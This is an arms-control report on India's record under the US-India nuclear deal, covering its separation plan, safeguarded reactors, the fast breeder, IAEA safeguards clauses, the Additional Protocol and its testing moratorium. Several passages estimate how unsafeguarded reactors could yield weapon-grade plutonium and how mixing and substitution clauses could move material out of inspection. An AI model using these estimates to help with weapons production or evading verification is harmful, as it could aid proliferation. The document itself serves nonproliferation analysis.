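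The Rajasthan pool is not among the 29 entries. In December 2018, the Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Facilities under IAEA Safeguards* (2018), an answer to a question in parliament, put the total under safeguards at 26 facilities. The IAEA's list had the same number at the time, so the pool was not under an older agreement either. The IAEA published one further addition in January 2023. Even if that was the Rajasthan pool, India missed the date by more than 13 years.

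India also said it was "willing to accept" safeguards on its reprocessing plant at Tarapur "in the 'campaign' mode after 2010". In this mode, inspectors would be there only while the plant processed safeguarded fuel. The plant is not on the list, but the list's entries are permanent, so it could omit a temporary arrangement. According to the department's 2018 answer, the facilities under safeguards were power reactors, fuel fabrication plants and material stores, so no campaign seems to have been under way then.

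| Item in the plan | What India promised | What the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 thermal power reactors | Offer them between 2006 and 2014 | All 14 listed, the last pair in December 2014 | Kept |
| Cirus | Shut it permanently in 2010 | Shut on 31 December 2010 | Kept |
| Apsara fuel core | Move it out of the Bhabha center and make it available for safeguards in 2010 | A material store at Tarapur listed in 2014, contents not public | Not testable on open evidence |
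| Nuclear Fuel Complex | Offer specified units by 2008 | Six units listed in October 2009 | Kept, about a year late |
| Tarapur spent-fuel pool | Offer it between 2006 and 2009 | Listed in December 2012 | Kept, three years late |
| Rajasthan spent-fuel pool | Offer it between 2006 and 2009 | Not listed by August 2020 | Broken |
| Tarapur reprocessing plant | Accept safeguards during campaigns after 2010 | Not listed; no public record of a campaign | Not testable on open evidence |
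| Three heavy-water plants | Designate them civilian between 2006 and 2009, without safeguards | Nobody outside India checks where the heavy water goes | Not testable on open evidence |
| Future civilian thermal reactors | Safeguards on every one | Every reactor India has called civilian is listed | Kept |
| Future civilian breeder reactors | Safeguards on every one | India has not called any breeder civilian | Never triggered |

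The plan also listed nine research institutes as civilian, including a cancer hospital and a mathematics institute. India called them "safeguards-irrelevant", so listing them as civilian had no effect on safeguards.

The missed dates had no known consequence. President Obama certified in February 2010 that India's declaration was not materially inconsistent with the plan, although the date for the spent-fuel pools had just passed and neither pool was on the list. The Rajasthan pool may matter little in practice if it holds only fuel from safeguarded reactors. But India left its dated promise about the pool unfulfilled for more than a decade, and the United States did not publicly treat this as a breach.

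No facility had been removed from the list by August 2020, but the government had assured parliament in its 2018 answer that India's agreement with the IAEA has "adequate provisions for termination" of safeguards on a facility.

### The reactors in 2026

India had 24 power reactors in commercial operation in December 2025, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Power Plants and Projects in the Country* (2025). That count leaves out Rajasthan 1, which has been shut for years but is still on the IAEA's list. Comparing the two lists shows that 16 of the 24 reactors are under safeguards and eight are not.

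| Station | Under safeguards | Outside safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapur | Units 1 and 2 (320 MW) | Units 3 and 4 (1,080 MW) |
| Rajasthan | Units 2 to 7 (1,780 MW) | None |
| Madras, at Kalpakkam | None | Units 1 and 2 (440 MW) |
| Kudankulam | Units 1 and 2 (2,000 MW) | None |
| Narora | Units 1 and 2 (440 MW) | None |
| Kakrapar | Units 1 to 4 (1,840 MW) | None |
| Kaiga | None | Units 1 to 4 (880 MW) |
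| Total | 16 reactors (6,380 MW) | 8 reactors (2,400 MW) |

The share of India's reactor capacity under safeguards has risen to 73 percent. The eight reactors outside safeguards are the same eight that India kept off the civilian side in 2006, and it is extending the life of some of them. Four reactors were being refurbished in December 2025, including two unsafeguarded ones, Madras 1 and Kaiga 1. Kaiga 1 restarted on 22 November 2026 with new coolant channels, after 600 days of work, according to World Nuclear News' *Start-up milestones for Indian plants* (2026).

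India has added three thermal reactors to the original 22 and put all three under safeguards. They are Kakrapar 3 and 4 and Rajasthan 7, Indian-designed reactors of 700 megawatts each. India listed the Kakrapar reactors for safeguards in 2017 and Rajasthan 7 in 2019, while they were still under construction. It also listed Rajasthan 8 in 2019, and that reactor received permission for its first approach to a chain reaction on 19 November 2026. Once it is operating, 17 of 25 thermal reactors will be under safeguards.

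India has done more than the plan required, because it could have called any of these reactors strategic. It plans 16 of this type. The other 12 were not on the list in August 2020, and ten of those were still in preparatory work or earlier in late 2025. Two of the ten, Kaiga 5 and 6, are planned for a site where India has kept every existing reactor outside safeguards. If India offers them for safeguards, that will be stronger evidence of a settled policy than offering another pair at Rajasthan.

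But the percentage is a poor measure of how far the deal limits India's weapons. India has made its weapons plutonium mainly in Cirus and Dhruva, research reactors that aren't counted because they generate no electricity. India could put every power reactor under safeguards, report 100 percent, and keep making plutonium in Dhruva.

### The fast breeder

The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam may turn out to be the most important plant outside safeguards. Its core burns plutonium mixed with uranium. A blanket of uranium surrounds the core, and some of it turns into plutonium as it absorbs escaping neutrons, as The Telegraph India's *India takes second leap towards energy security as Kalpakkam reactor achieves criticality* explains. The reactor is designed to make more fuel than it uses.

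The plutonium in the blanket is much better for weapons than the plutonium in the core. During the long time plutonium spends in an ordinary power reactor, some of its plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and can set off a bomb's chain reaction too early. Plutonium in the blanket absorbs few extra neutrons, so it is almost pure plutonium-239. A breeder fueled with plutonium poorly suited to weapons can therefore produce weapon-grade plutonium. Independent physicists have estimated that this reactor could make about 140 kilograms of it a year, more than five times the 25 kilograms Dhruva could make.

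Construction of the fast breeder reactor at Kalpakkam began in 2004. In early 2016, officials expected it to start that April. It achieved its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to *Why Kalpakkam's criticality is India's big nuclear moment* (Purkayastha, 2026). *India's first fast breeder reactor nearing power production at Kalpakkam* (The New Indian Express) reported that in June it was still in low-power tests and not yet connected to the grid. The operator planned to begin supplying power in stages from December, according to *BHAVINI seeks transmission line operation ahead of Kalpakkam PFBR launch* (DT Next). The reactor has therefore contributed nothing to India's arsenal so far.

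India broke no promise by keeping the reactor outside safeguards. In the plan, India said it was "not in a position to accept safeguards" on this reactor or on a smaller test breeder at the same site. India explained that the breeder program was still at the research stage and its technology would take time to mature. That reason gets weaker as the reactor approaches commercial operation. But India's promise to accept safeguards on future civilian breeders has no date, and India decides when a breeder becomes civilian.

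### Private operators

The Indian state ran every nuclear power plant until the SHANTI Act (Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India) ended its monopoly. The two houses of parliament passed the act on 17 and 18 December 2025, and the president signed it on 20 December (Oak and Budhwar, 2026, *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*). Licensed private firms may now build, own and operate nuclear power plants and make fuel for them.

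Under the SHANTI Act, the government kept control of the activities closest to weapons. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Safeguards under SHANTI Act* (2026), a reply to a question asked by a member of parliament in January 2026, lists enrichment, spent fuel management and heavy water production as exclusive to the central government. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defense research institute, describes a partial exception that allows private firms to enrich uranium up to a low threshold. The department uses "safeguards" to mean domestic control. Operators must account for their nuclear material, but the reply does not mention the IAEA or the classification of plants as civilian.

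The act does not formally change how India separates civil from military facilities. A private plant, like a state plant, becomes subject to inspection only if the government offers it. Most private plants will still probably be classed as civilian, because a company would struggle to explain to lenders why the state might want its reactor for weapons, and a plant outside safeguards cannot use imported fuel.

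India also plans to expand its nuclear capacity from under 9 gigawatts to 100 by 2047. State companies under the Department of Atomic Energy would supply 58 to 60 gigawatts, and other public and private companies the rest. If India classed all the new capacity as civilian, the present eight unsafeguarded reactors would make up between 2 and 3 percent of the total, but they could still make as much plutonium as they do now.

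Private ownership also gives less protection than it may seem to, because the government keeps control of spent fuel. If the government left a private reactor outside safeguards, it would still receive that reactor's plutonium.

### Three streams instead of two

Robertson and Carlson argued in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in April 2016, that the plan divides India's nuclear plants into three groups, rather than the two, civil and military, that people often assume. Some plants are civilian and safeguarded, some are military, and others do civilian work without safeguards. Carlson had previously run Australia's safeguards office.

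The middle group matters because it includes power reactors, such as Kaiga 1 to 4, that supply the public grid but whose use of plutonium nobody outside India can verify. Robertson and Carlson considered the relationships among the three groups opaque, and expected the overlap to grow as India expanded its power program and its enrichment and reprocessing plants. They also found that the safeguards agreement lets some civilian plants add to India's stock of unsafeguarded material, a problem that depends on the rules for mixing safeguarded and unsafeguarded material. They wanted India to give up those options and accept continuous safeguards on the sensitive parts of its power industry. They also urged supplier countries to consider the incomplete separation when setting their terms.

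India replies that the plan never promised more than this. According to the plan, both governments had agreed that the purpose "was not to constrain India's strategic programme". They wanted a guarantee only that India would not divert foreign nuclear supplies from civilian use or pass them on to other countries without safeguards. In 2018 the Department of Atomic Energy again described the policy as offering for safeguards the facilities that India needs for energy and has designated as civilian.

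India is right about the wording, although the joint statement's phrase about separating "civilian and military nuclear facilities and programs" suggests a cleaner division. The United States accepted the Separation Plan with eight power reactors and the breeder left out, and Bush then told Congress that the plan was credible. India therefore kept its general promise to separate its civil and military facilities, since the United States had asked for the separation and agreed to India's definition of it before any trade began. Robertson and Carlson's finding does not show that India broke its word, but it is a good criticism of the terms and a warning to suppliers who assume that everything outside the military program is under inspection.

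### What imported uranium frees

The middle group is also where fungibility, the freeing of Indian uranium by imports, would have its effect. India uses imported uranium in the reactors under safeguards and its own uranium in the others, according to Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022). By a rough calculation, imports could free about 250 tonnes of Indian uranium a year, the amount needed by the eight Indian-built reactors that India agreed to put under safeguards. India's 220-megawatt reactors turn about 29 percent of their heat into electricity, so each produces about 760 megawatts of heat at full power, or about 222,000 megawatt-days a year if it runs 80 percent of the time. A tonne of natural uranium in such a reactor typically yields about 7,000 megawatt-days before the operators replace it, so each reactor needs about 32 tonnes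 a year.

Dhruva could use far less than that. To get plutonium suitable for weapons, operators take the fuel out early, after about 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne, before much plutonium-240 builds up. Running at 100 megawatts for 250 days, Dhruva would need about 25 tonnes of uranium a year and make about 25 kilograms of plutonium. At four kilograms a warhead, a common assumption in recent estimates, that is enough for six warheads a year. Even when uranium was scarce, India could have freed up 25 tonnes a year by running its power reactors a little less. This supports the Bush administration's argument that India did not need imports to keep enlarging its arsenal.

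The critics' argument is stronger if India also uses a power reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Replacing the fuel in one unsafeguarded 220-megawatt reactor seven times as often as usual would produce roughly 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 50 warheads, while the reactor still supplied electricity. The reactor would need about 220 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 32, and the imports would free enough domestic uranium to cover the extra 190 tonnes. Before the deal, India would have had to shut down several other reactors to find that much uranium.

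India would also have to reprocess the extra fuel. The Carnegie Endowment notes that reprocessing is complicated and expensive, and that India has had trouble running its plants consistently. Uranium supply is therefore only one limit on production, and the only one that imports ease.

Uranium imports appear to have greatly eased India's fuel shortage. Engineering News reported that India imported about 7,500 tonnes of uranium from Kazakhstan and Canada over three years. That is several times what its safeguarded heavy-water reactors would have used in that time, so much of it presumably went into a reserve. The unsafeguarded reactors, which have a combined capacity of 2,400 megawatts, still run on Indian uranium, according to CAPSS (2026). They need about 345 tonnes a year, by the same calculation used for the safeguarded reactors.

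India never promised not to use the freed uranium for weapons, so there is no condition here to break.

### What India appears to have produced

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent expert group, estimates that India had produced about 730 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium by the start of 2026, give or take 170. Using that figure, the Federation of American Scientists calculated that India had enough for 140 to 225 warheads and might have assembled as many as 190, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). The range works out to four kilograms of plutonium per warhead.

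According to ThePrint, SIPRI also estimates that India had 190 warheads in January 2026, up from 180 a year earlier, and believes that India has deployed about 12 of them and keeps the rest in storage. The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence because Kristensen and Korda (2026), who wrote the SIPRI chapter in *World nuclear forces*, also work on the Federation's estimates. India publishes no figures of its own.

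If the IPFM is right, India has made much less plutonium for weapons than it could have. One power reactor running as described above would produce the estimated 730 kilograms in less than four years, and India has been making plutonium since the 1960s. But the estimate does not rule out that India briefly used a power reactor this way. It is based mainly on how much the research reactors at Trombay could have produced, so it would not include plutonium made secretly elsewhere.

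Some published figures are much larger. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported 2,000 potential warheads, a figure the Carnegie Endowment traced to a calculation that included plutonium from power reactors, much of it still in spent fuel. Such figures indicate how many warheads India might build after years of reprocessing and should not be read as estimates of its arsenal.

The plutonium that India has already separated is a more serious concern. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor puts the total at about 10 tonnes and counts only 0.7 tonnes as available for weapons. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (IPFM, 2026) treats plutonium as unavailable if a state made it outside its weapons program or has promised not to use it in weapons. Plutonium from India's unsafeguarded power reactors meets only the first condition. India set it aside as fuel for breeders and could change its mind. The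 other 9.3 tonnes would be enough for more than a thousand weapons at eight kilograms each, the amount the IAEA uses for planning inspections, though how much of it is under safeguards is not public.

India also had about 5.7 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2024, plus or minus 2 tonnes, according to IPFM's *Countries*. The panel believes most of it is for submarine reactors and assumes it is 30 to 45 percent uranium-235, far below the roughly 90 percent usual in weapons. India is expanding the plant that makes it, at Rattehalli in the south. The Separation Plan did not include any enrichment plant.

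Some writers in Pakistan see the growth of India's arsenal as the real purpose of the deal. *Indo-US Civil Nuclear Deal* (Jaffer 2019), published by a research institute in Islamabad, argues that civil trade was a cover for strengthening India against China. American officials did want a stronger India, but the estimates do not show that imported uranium enlarged its arsenal. Pakistan has about 170 warheads by SIPRI's count, though it never received an exemption like India's. The Federation of American Scientists considers it unlikely that India will build many more warheads than its missiles, aircraft and submarines can carry, so the number of launchers may now limit the arsenal more than the supply of uranium does.

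## What inspectors in India may check: the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol

India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which took effect on 11 May 2009 and was published as INFCIRC/754, opens with a promise that nothing under safeguards will go into a nuclear weapon or "further any other military purpose". India promised nothing about the domestic uranium that imports free up. Whether inspectors could detect a breach of the safeguards promise depends on a few of the agreement's 130 paragraphs, mainly those on which plants and materials count as safeguarded and when they stop counting.

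### Where inspectors can go

Under paragraph 14, India adds a facility to the agreement "on the basis of its sole determination". The IAEA cannot require India to add one, and inspectors may visit only what the agreement covers.

Besides the listed plants, the safeguards agreement covers imported material and equipment, if India's agreement with the supplier requires safeguards, and any plutonium that comes from a listed plant or from imported fuel. India must report each import within four weeks of its arrival. According to Carlson (2015), in *Nonproliferation Benefits of India Deal Remain Elusive*, every established uranium supplier belongs to the NPT and so must require safeguards, but it was not known whether all of them did.

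India can send safeguarded material to a plant that is not on the list. Under paragraph 11(f), that plant comes under safeguards, but only "while" it produces, processes, uses or stores the material. Before sending the material, India has to notify the agency, let it review the plant's design, and wait for the agency to confirm that it has arranged inspections. Inspectors lose their right to be at the plant once the material leaves, and they never learn what the plant did before the material arrived or does afterwards.

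Inspectors have strong rights at listed plants. If a reactor could make more than 60 "effective kilograms" of nuclear material a year (for plutonium, these are ordinary kilograms), inspectors have access at all times and can come unannounced where effective safeguards require it. Figures in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014) imply that a 220-megawatt Indian reactor makes nearly 120 kilograms of plutonium a year, so the Indian-built reactors on the list should easily qualify. The agency must still carry out no more inspections than it needs.

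If inspectors find a discrepancy, the agency must give India a chance to explain before it draws any conclusion. If the Board of Governors then finds that India has not complied, it calls on India to remedy the breach. If India does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board can take the measures in the agency's statute, such as cutting off the agency's assistance to India.

Outsiders would learn little of this. Under paragraph 8, the agency may publish summary lists of what it safeguards if the Board agrees. It may publish more only if the states directly concerned also consent. The same clause appears in the older safeguards texts that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprinted in its briefing book on the NPT, so India did not negotiate this secrecy specially.

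### Mixing and swapping material

India can process safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel in the same reprocessing plant, even if the plant is not on the list. Paragraph 84 lets India and the agency agree on special arrangements for this. Inspectors stay in the fuel storage area until safeguarded fuel moves into the rest of the plant, then follow it. If they cannot measure it separately, they apply safeguards to everything in that campaign, the run between two wash-outs of the equipment. When the campaign ends, India and the agency agree which part of the output stays under safeguards.

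Suppose a campaign combines fuel containing 60 kilograms of safeguarded plutonium with fuel containing 40 kilograms of unsafeguarded plutonium. About 60 kilograms should stay under safeguards, after an allowance for losses. If measurements of the total are accurate to 1 percent, the division could be wrong by a kilogram without anyone noticing. If they are accurate only to 10 percent, Milhollin's worst case, it could be wrong by ten kilograms, which is enough for a weapon.

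The rule for blending plutonium, in paragraph 96, is tighter. Only part of a blend has to stay under safeguards if safeguarded plutonium supplies less than 30 percent of its fissionable isotopes. If India blended two kilograms of safeguarded plutonium containing 95 percent fissionable isotopes with ten kilograms of its own containing 65 percent, the safeguarded plutonium would supply 23 percent. But the formula weights plutonium by the square of its fissionable share, so India would have to leave 3.7 of the 12 kilograms under safeguards, and would have less fissionable plutonium outside safeguards than before.

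Paragraph 30(d) lets India, with the agency's agreement, remove safeguarded plutonium if it puts in other plutonium with at least as much fissionable material, at a similar or higher concentration. India therefore could not put in plutonium from a power reactor and take out weapon-grade plutonium. But the clause does not require the substitute to be in the same form, so the agency could in principle accept plutonium still in spent fuel in return for plutonium that India has already separated, which would be much quicker to use.

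Paragraph 27 also allows a temporary exchange. Safeguards on plutonium in fuel sent for reprocessing can be suspended for up to six months if India places under safeguards, in its place, uranium enriched to at least 90 percent, with a uranium-235 content equal in weight to the plutonium. India may have little uranium that qualifies, since most of its stock is probably far less enriched.

These exchanges need not enlarge the unsafeguarded stock, but they make it hard for a supplier to track the material it sold. The IAEA does not distinguish materials by origin, so Australia, Canada and several other suppliers normally want their own accounts. India refused to let them track their material and said IAEA safeguards were enough. According to Carlson, the United States seemed to have found a solution in 2015. It would sell fuel only for American-supplied reactors and keep that fuel separate from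 the rest of India's program. India would provide enough operating data for American officials to calculate how much plutonium the reactors made.

### How paragraph 25 works

Paragraph 25 applies to a reactor that burns safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel together. It requires safeguards on all the new plutonium only if the safeguarded fuel is a large enough part of the total. One could argue that all the new plutonium should be under safeguards whatever the share, because neutrons from the safeguarded fuel help to make plutonium throughout the reactor.

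The agency calculates the ratio of fissionable isotopes in the safeguarded fuel to all fissionable isotopes in the reactor. If the ratio is below 0.3, that fraction of the new plutonium stays under safeguards and the rest is exempt. If it is 0.3 or higher, none of the plutonium is exempt. The agency repeats the calculation each time the operator changes the fuel.

| Safeguarded share of fissionable isotopes in the reactor | Of every 100 kg of plutonium made, under safeguards | Exempt |
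|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 kg | 90 kg |
| 20% | 20 kg | 80 kg |
| 29% | 29 kg | 71 kg |
| 30% or more | 100 kg | 0 kg |

The exemption in paragraph 25 applies only to plutonium that would be safeguarded "only because" safeguarded material helped to make it. Plutonium from a listed reactor is safeguarded anyway. The exemption can therefore matter only at unlisted reactors, which are the eight unsafeguarded power reactors, Dhruva and the breeders at Kalpakkam.

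Imported fuel is unlikely to end up in India's breeder reactors, since the suppliers' waiver covers sales for civil facilities under safeguards. More plausibly, India could fuel them with plutonium recovered from its own listed reactors. If safeguarded plutonium supplied 20 percent of the fissionable isotopes in the larger breeder, 28 of the 140 kilograms of plutonium it could make in a year would stay under safeguards and 112 would not.

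Under the rule, when a fifth of a reactor's fuel is safeguarded, a fifth of its product is too. That share can understate how much the safeguarded fuel contributes, because a reactor needs a minimum amount of fuel to sustain a chain reaction. If India were a fifth short, safeguarded plutonium would let it run a reactor it otherwise could not, and most of the output would be free of inspection. Using that output in weapons would be hard to reconcile with India's promise that safeguarded items would not further any military purpose, although India could reply that the agreement explicitly exempts the plutonium.

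No use of paragraph 25 is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that it has never been used, because the agency could not publish such information without India's consent. India had a reason to want more plutonium than its research reactors made. In 2006 an interviewer asked Kakodkar, of the Atomic Energy Commission, whether the research reactors Cirus and Dhruva met the country's strategic need or whether it also needed civilian reactors. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, he answered that it needed more, "Not from civilian reactors, but from power reactors". He presumably meant the power reactors India was keeping off the civilian list.

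### When safeguards end

Under paragraph 32 of the safeguards agreement, safeguards on a listed facility end only after India and the agency jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. The agreement itself lasts until safeguards have ended on everything it covers, or until both parties agree to end it. India has no right to withdraw by giving notice, whereas an NPT member can leave that treaty on three months' notice.

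Nuclear material can leave safeguards more easily. Under paragraph 30, safeguards on it end if India returns it to the supplier, sends it abroad to be safeguarded there, uses it up, dilutes it beyond practical recovery or replaces it with a substitute. India can also use its own uranium in a listed reactor, separate out the plutonium and withdraw the leftover uranium from safeguards, as long as the plutonium stays under them. Paragraph 29 requires termination to take account of a 1973 IAEA paper, which ties how long safeguards last to how long supplied items remain in use.

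The preamble, but none of these clauses, mentions a loss of fuel. It repeats the Separation Plan's statement that India may take "corrective measures", a term the plan does not define, if foreign supplies fail.

On the mildest interpretation, India would run the reactors on its own uranium, draw on a reserve or find another seller. The agreement already permits all of this without reducing safeguards, so India needed no special reservation for it. Critics worried about another interpretation, under which India might withdraw its own reactors from inspection and fuel them with uranium that suppliers have no say over.

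ElBaradei's view that the termination rules prevail is stronger than the legal case India could make for withdrawal. India could cite the preamble, which ties its consent to fuel supply, and paragraph 10, which preserves its other rights under international law. But a preamble usually helps to interpret a treaty's rules and does not override them, and paragraph 32 has no exception for a fuel shortage. India is not known to have taken any corrective measure, so the verdict on this reservation is *never triggered*.

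### The Additional Protocol

Safeguards agreements of this kind help the IAEA check what a country has declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol to help it find anything missing from those declarations. The model contains 30 specific reporting requirements, on matters such as uranium mining, nuclear imports and fuel-cycle research. It also gives inspectors "complementary access", which lets them visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of nuclear work.

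India chose which parts of the model to accept. It sent the agency a list of those parts in September 2008, and the agency's staff wrote a draft from it. That same month, Bush found that India was making "substantial progress" toward a protocol. The Board approved the draft on 3 March 2009. Crail (2009) reported in *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol* that India agreed to provide information only on nuclear-related exports. India accepted no complementary access, and the agency may not "hinder or otherwise interfere" with activities outside the safeguards agreement.

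Export reports mainly help the agency check other countries. It can compare what India says it sold with what a buyer says it received, and a mismatch might reveal a secret program in the buyer's country. India must report sales to states without nuclear weapons when they exceed 10 tons of raw uranium or 20 tons of raw thorium a year. Since India buys uranium, it probably seldom has to report uranium sales.

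Indian officials told reporters that India's Additional Protocol was "far less intrusive" than the model and would essentially collect data on exports, according to the India Environment Portal's *India more open to n-inspections*. Sethi (2014), in *Indian Ratification Of The Additional Protocol*, made a stronger case for it, pointing out that the agency can designate any of its officials as an inspector, obtain multiple-entry visas for inspectors to visit at short notice, and leave monitoring equipment running at civilian sites. These improvements are useful, but they make it easier to inspect places the agency could already inspect.

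Carlson compared India's terms with those of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which, like India, do not have to accept safeguards on all their facilities.

| State | Plants covered by its safeguards agreement | What its Additional Protocol covers |
|---|---|---|
| NPT members without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Where in force, the model text, including access to undeclared places |
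| United States and United Kingdom | All civilian facilities eligible | All civilian facilities; the United States can exclude activities of direct national security significance |
| France | Eligible if they hold material under safeguards commitments to other countries | Less than the model text |
| China and Russia | Those the state makes eligible | At least the facilities in joint programs with states without nuclear weapons |
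| India | Those India lists, and others while they hold safeguarded material | Exports; no facilities |

India's protocol is the weakest in the table, but its safeguards agreement compares better. The agency inspects every listed plant in India but only a few of the eligible plants in the five recognized states. India has also put a larger share of its facilities under safeguards than China or Russia has, and the recognized states can withdraw material from safeguards that India would have to keep there.

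American diplomats knew the protocol was weak. In 2009 Gregory Schulte, the US ambassador to the IAEA, wrote in a cable, later published by WikiLeaks, that it did "not even go as far" as those of Russia and China. Agency officials thought it set a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil, he added, but the Board still approved the text.

India signed the protocol on 15 May 2009 but did not bring it into force until 25 July 2014, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*. World Nuclear News' *India's Additional Protocol comes into force* (2014) reports that progress had stalled during Singh's last years in office. The next government took office in late May 2014 and announced the ratification on 23 June, three days before the Nuclear Suppliers Group met to discuss topics including India's wish to join.

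### What the IAEA concludes each year

The agency publishes a conclusion about India every year in its safeguards statement. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report, gives the results for 2025, in which most countries fall into three grades.

In 75 countries with full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol, the agency concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. That conclusion requires it to look for undeclared material and find no sign of any. In 63 other countries with the same agreements, it had not finished looking, and it concluded only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. It concluded the same for 32 countries with full-scope safeguards but no protocol in force.

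Although India has an Additional Protocol in force, the agency's conclusion for it covers only "nuclear material, facilities or other items to which safeguards had been applied". The agency concluded that these remained in peaceful activities in 2025, and it used the same wording for India, Israel and Pakistan in 2024. In June 2026 the European Union told the Board that full-scope safeguards together with an Additional Protocol are the current standard of verification under the NPT, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. India has only the protocol, in a version that gives the agency no means of searching for undeclared work.

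The agency's conclusion is good evidence that India has not diverted significant amounts of nuclear material from its listed plants. It does not cover reactors off the list, or plutonium that has left safeguards because it is exempt under paragraph 25 or because India has replaced it with a substitute. The agency could therefore report that everything under safeguards remained in peaceful use even if India had put that plutonium into warheads.

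### Is the agreement "not fit for purpose"?

Carlson's criticism is about these exemptions. In his later paper, *India's Nuclear Safeguards: Not Fit for Purpose* (2018), he argued that the agreement and the Separation Plan create an unverified "grey zone" between military and civilian material. In his view, the IAEA cannot rule out that India is using safeguarded material to benefit its weapons program. He thought the Nuclear Suppliers Group was unlikely to agree to admit India unless India amended both documents.

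The Indian reply is that these clauses are standard. Ramakumar, who had retired from the Department of Atomic Energy and was giving his personal views, defended paragraphs 11(f), 25, 30(d) and 96 one by one in *An Overview of Important Features of India's Safeguards Agreement (INFCIRC/754)*. He wrote that all four come from INFCIRC/66, the IAEA's model for item-specific safeguards, which is also the basis of its agreements with Israel and Pakistan. The agency had applied that model in India since 1969, alongside an unsafeguarded program, and had reached a clean conclusion every year. He found it "very intriguing" that the same provisions had now become a problem.

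The agency's account supports him on the origin of the text. According to a copy of an IAEA note that the Indian news site Rediff published, agency staff told the Board in 2008 that they had negotiated the draft using the Board's guidance for such agreements. Some Indians even thought the terms too strict. Chellaney (2008), in *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet*, complained that the accord largely resembled those with states that have no nuclear weapons.

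Ramakumar therefore has a good answer to the charge that India extracted special loopholes, but his answer to Carlson is weaker, because a standard clause can still be unsuitable. India makes plutonium for weapons and runs listed and unlisted plants side by side, so it could gain more from mixing material than a country whose only reactor came from abroad. The five recognized states also have separate military programs, and Carlson found that none of their safeguards agreements lets safeguarded material into unsafeguarded plants, or the reverse. Singh had said in 2005 that India would take on the same responsibilities and practices as such countries.

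Carlson's case is also incomplete, because he showed what the agreement permits but cited no instance of India doing it. Substitution needs the agency's consent, and India has to give notice before it blends material or moves it to an unlisted plant. The agency should therefore know whether India has used these clauses, but it cannot follow the material after it leaves safeguards, and it may not tell anyone else that the material has left.

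### Signing, implementing and learning

India *kept* its promises to sign. It signed the safeguards agreement in February 2009 and the Additional Protocol three months later.

India's record of implementing the two documents differs. It has kept the safeguards agreement at the listed plants, and the evidence for this is the IAEA's yearly conclusion rather than India's word. Ramakumar describes almost three years of work by the operators, the government and the IAEA to put the agreement into effect, including new accounting formats, electronic reporting and remote monitoring at a material store.

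India's promise to sign and adhere to an Additional Protocol "with respect to" its civilian facilities was *kept as worded but not as the asking side meant it*. Carlson believes India "reneged", because the text it signed does not apply to any facility. The Hyde Act had also called for a protocol that would apply to India's civil program. Sethi replied that India's circumstances are special and that the nuclear-weapon states also limit access on security grounds. But the United States accepted most of the IAEA's model protocol and then excluded sensitive activities, whereas India left most of the model out. The promise is not rated *broken* because it named no particular text, and the IAEA Board approved this one as a protocol to the agreement on civilian facilities. A stricter reader could reasonably side with Carlson. Nobody outside the agency can check whether India has reported its exports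 as the protocol requires.

Outsiders have learned much less from the inspections than the number of listed reactors suggests. The inspections support the claim that listed plants stayed in civilian use. Whether safeguarded fuel has helped India make plutonium for weapons is *not testable on open evidence*. India could change that without amending the agreement, because paragraph 8 lets the Board publish more if the states concerned consent. A yearly figure for the material exempted or substituted would show whether the clauses Carlson objects to have ever mattered.

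## India's testing moratorium

India's promise about testing is easier to check than its promises about plutonium, because foreign instruments can record the shock waves from a nuclear explosion without India's permission. It is also among the weakest in form, because in 2005 India committed only to continuing a policy it can end whenever it chooses.

### The wording since 1998

Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee set out the policy to parliament in May 1998, within weeks of the tests. According to the text published by the Acronym Institute (1998), a British disarmament group, he said that India would observe a "voluntary moratorium" and "refrain from conducting underground nuclear test explosions". He also said India was willing to "move towards a de jure formalisation of this declaration", which would give it legal force. The moratorium covered only underground explosions, but the 1963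 test ban already prohibited all other nuclear test explosions.

India presented the moratorium as its own idea. In December 1998 the government told the Rajya Sabha (1998), the upper house of parliament, that the moratorium was one of several proposals India had made soon after the tests, and that these proposals were the basis of its talks with the American envoy, Strobe Talbott. So when the United States listed the moratorium among India's undertakings seven years later, it was asking for something India had already offered to everyone.

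The wording hardly changed in the 2005 joint statement or in Mukherjee's 2008 statement, which called the moratorium "voluntary, unilateral". Ambassador Anupam Ray used the same two adjectives at the United Nations on 21 October 2025 and repeated Vajpayee's offer to formalize the policy (Ray 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray in the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*).

A unilateral statement can legally bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly declaring that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. But the court looked for an intention to be bound, and India's wording suggests that it had no such intention. India has offered for 27 years to give its moratorium legal force, so it evidently thinks the moratorium is not yet legally binding.

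India has also rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the obvious way to formalize its moratorium. According to its *Explanation of Vote* (2025), India voted in November 2025 against a paragraph on the treaty in a UN resolution, while stating that it still maintained its moratorium on "nuclear explosive testing". In the same document, India said it would not support moratoria on making fissile material because such a moratorium is "by its very nature voluntary, reversible and not verifiable". India's own testing moratorium is also voluntary and reversible.

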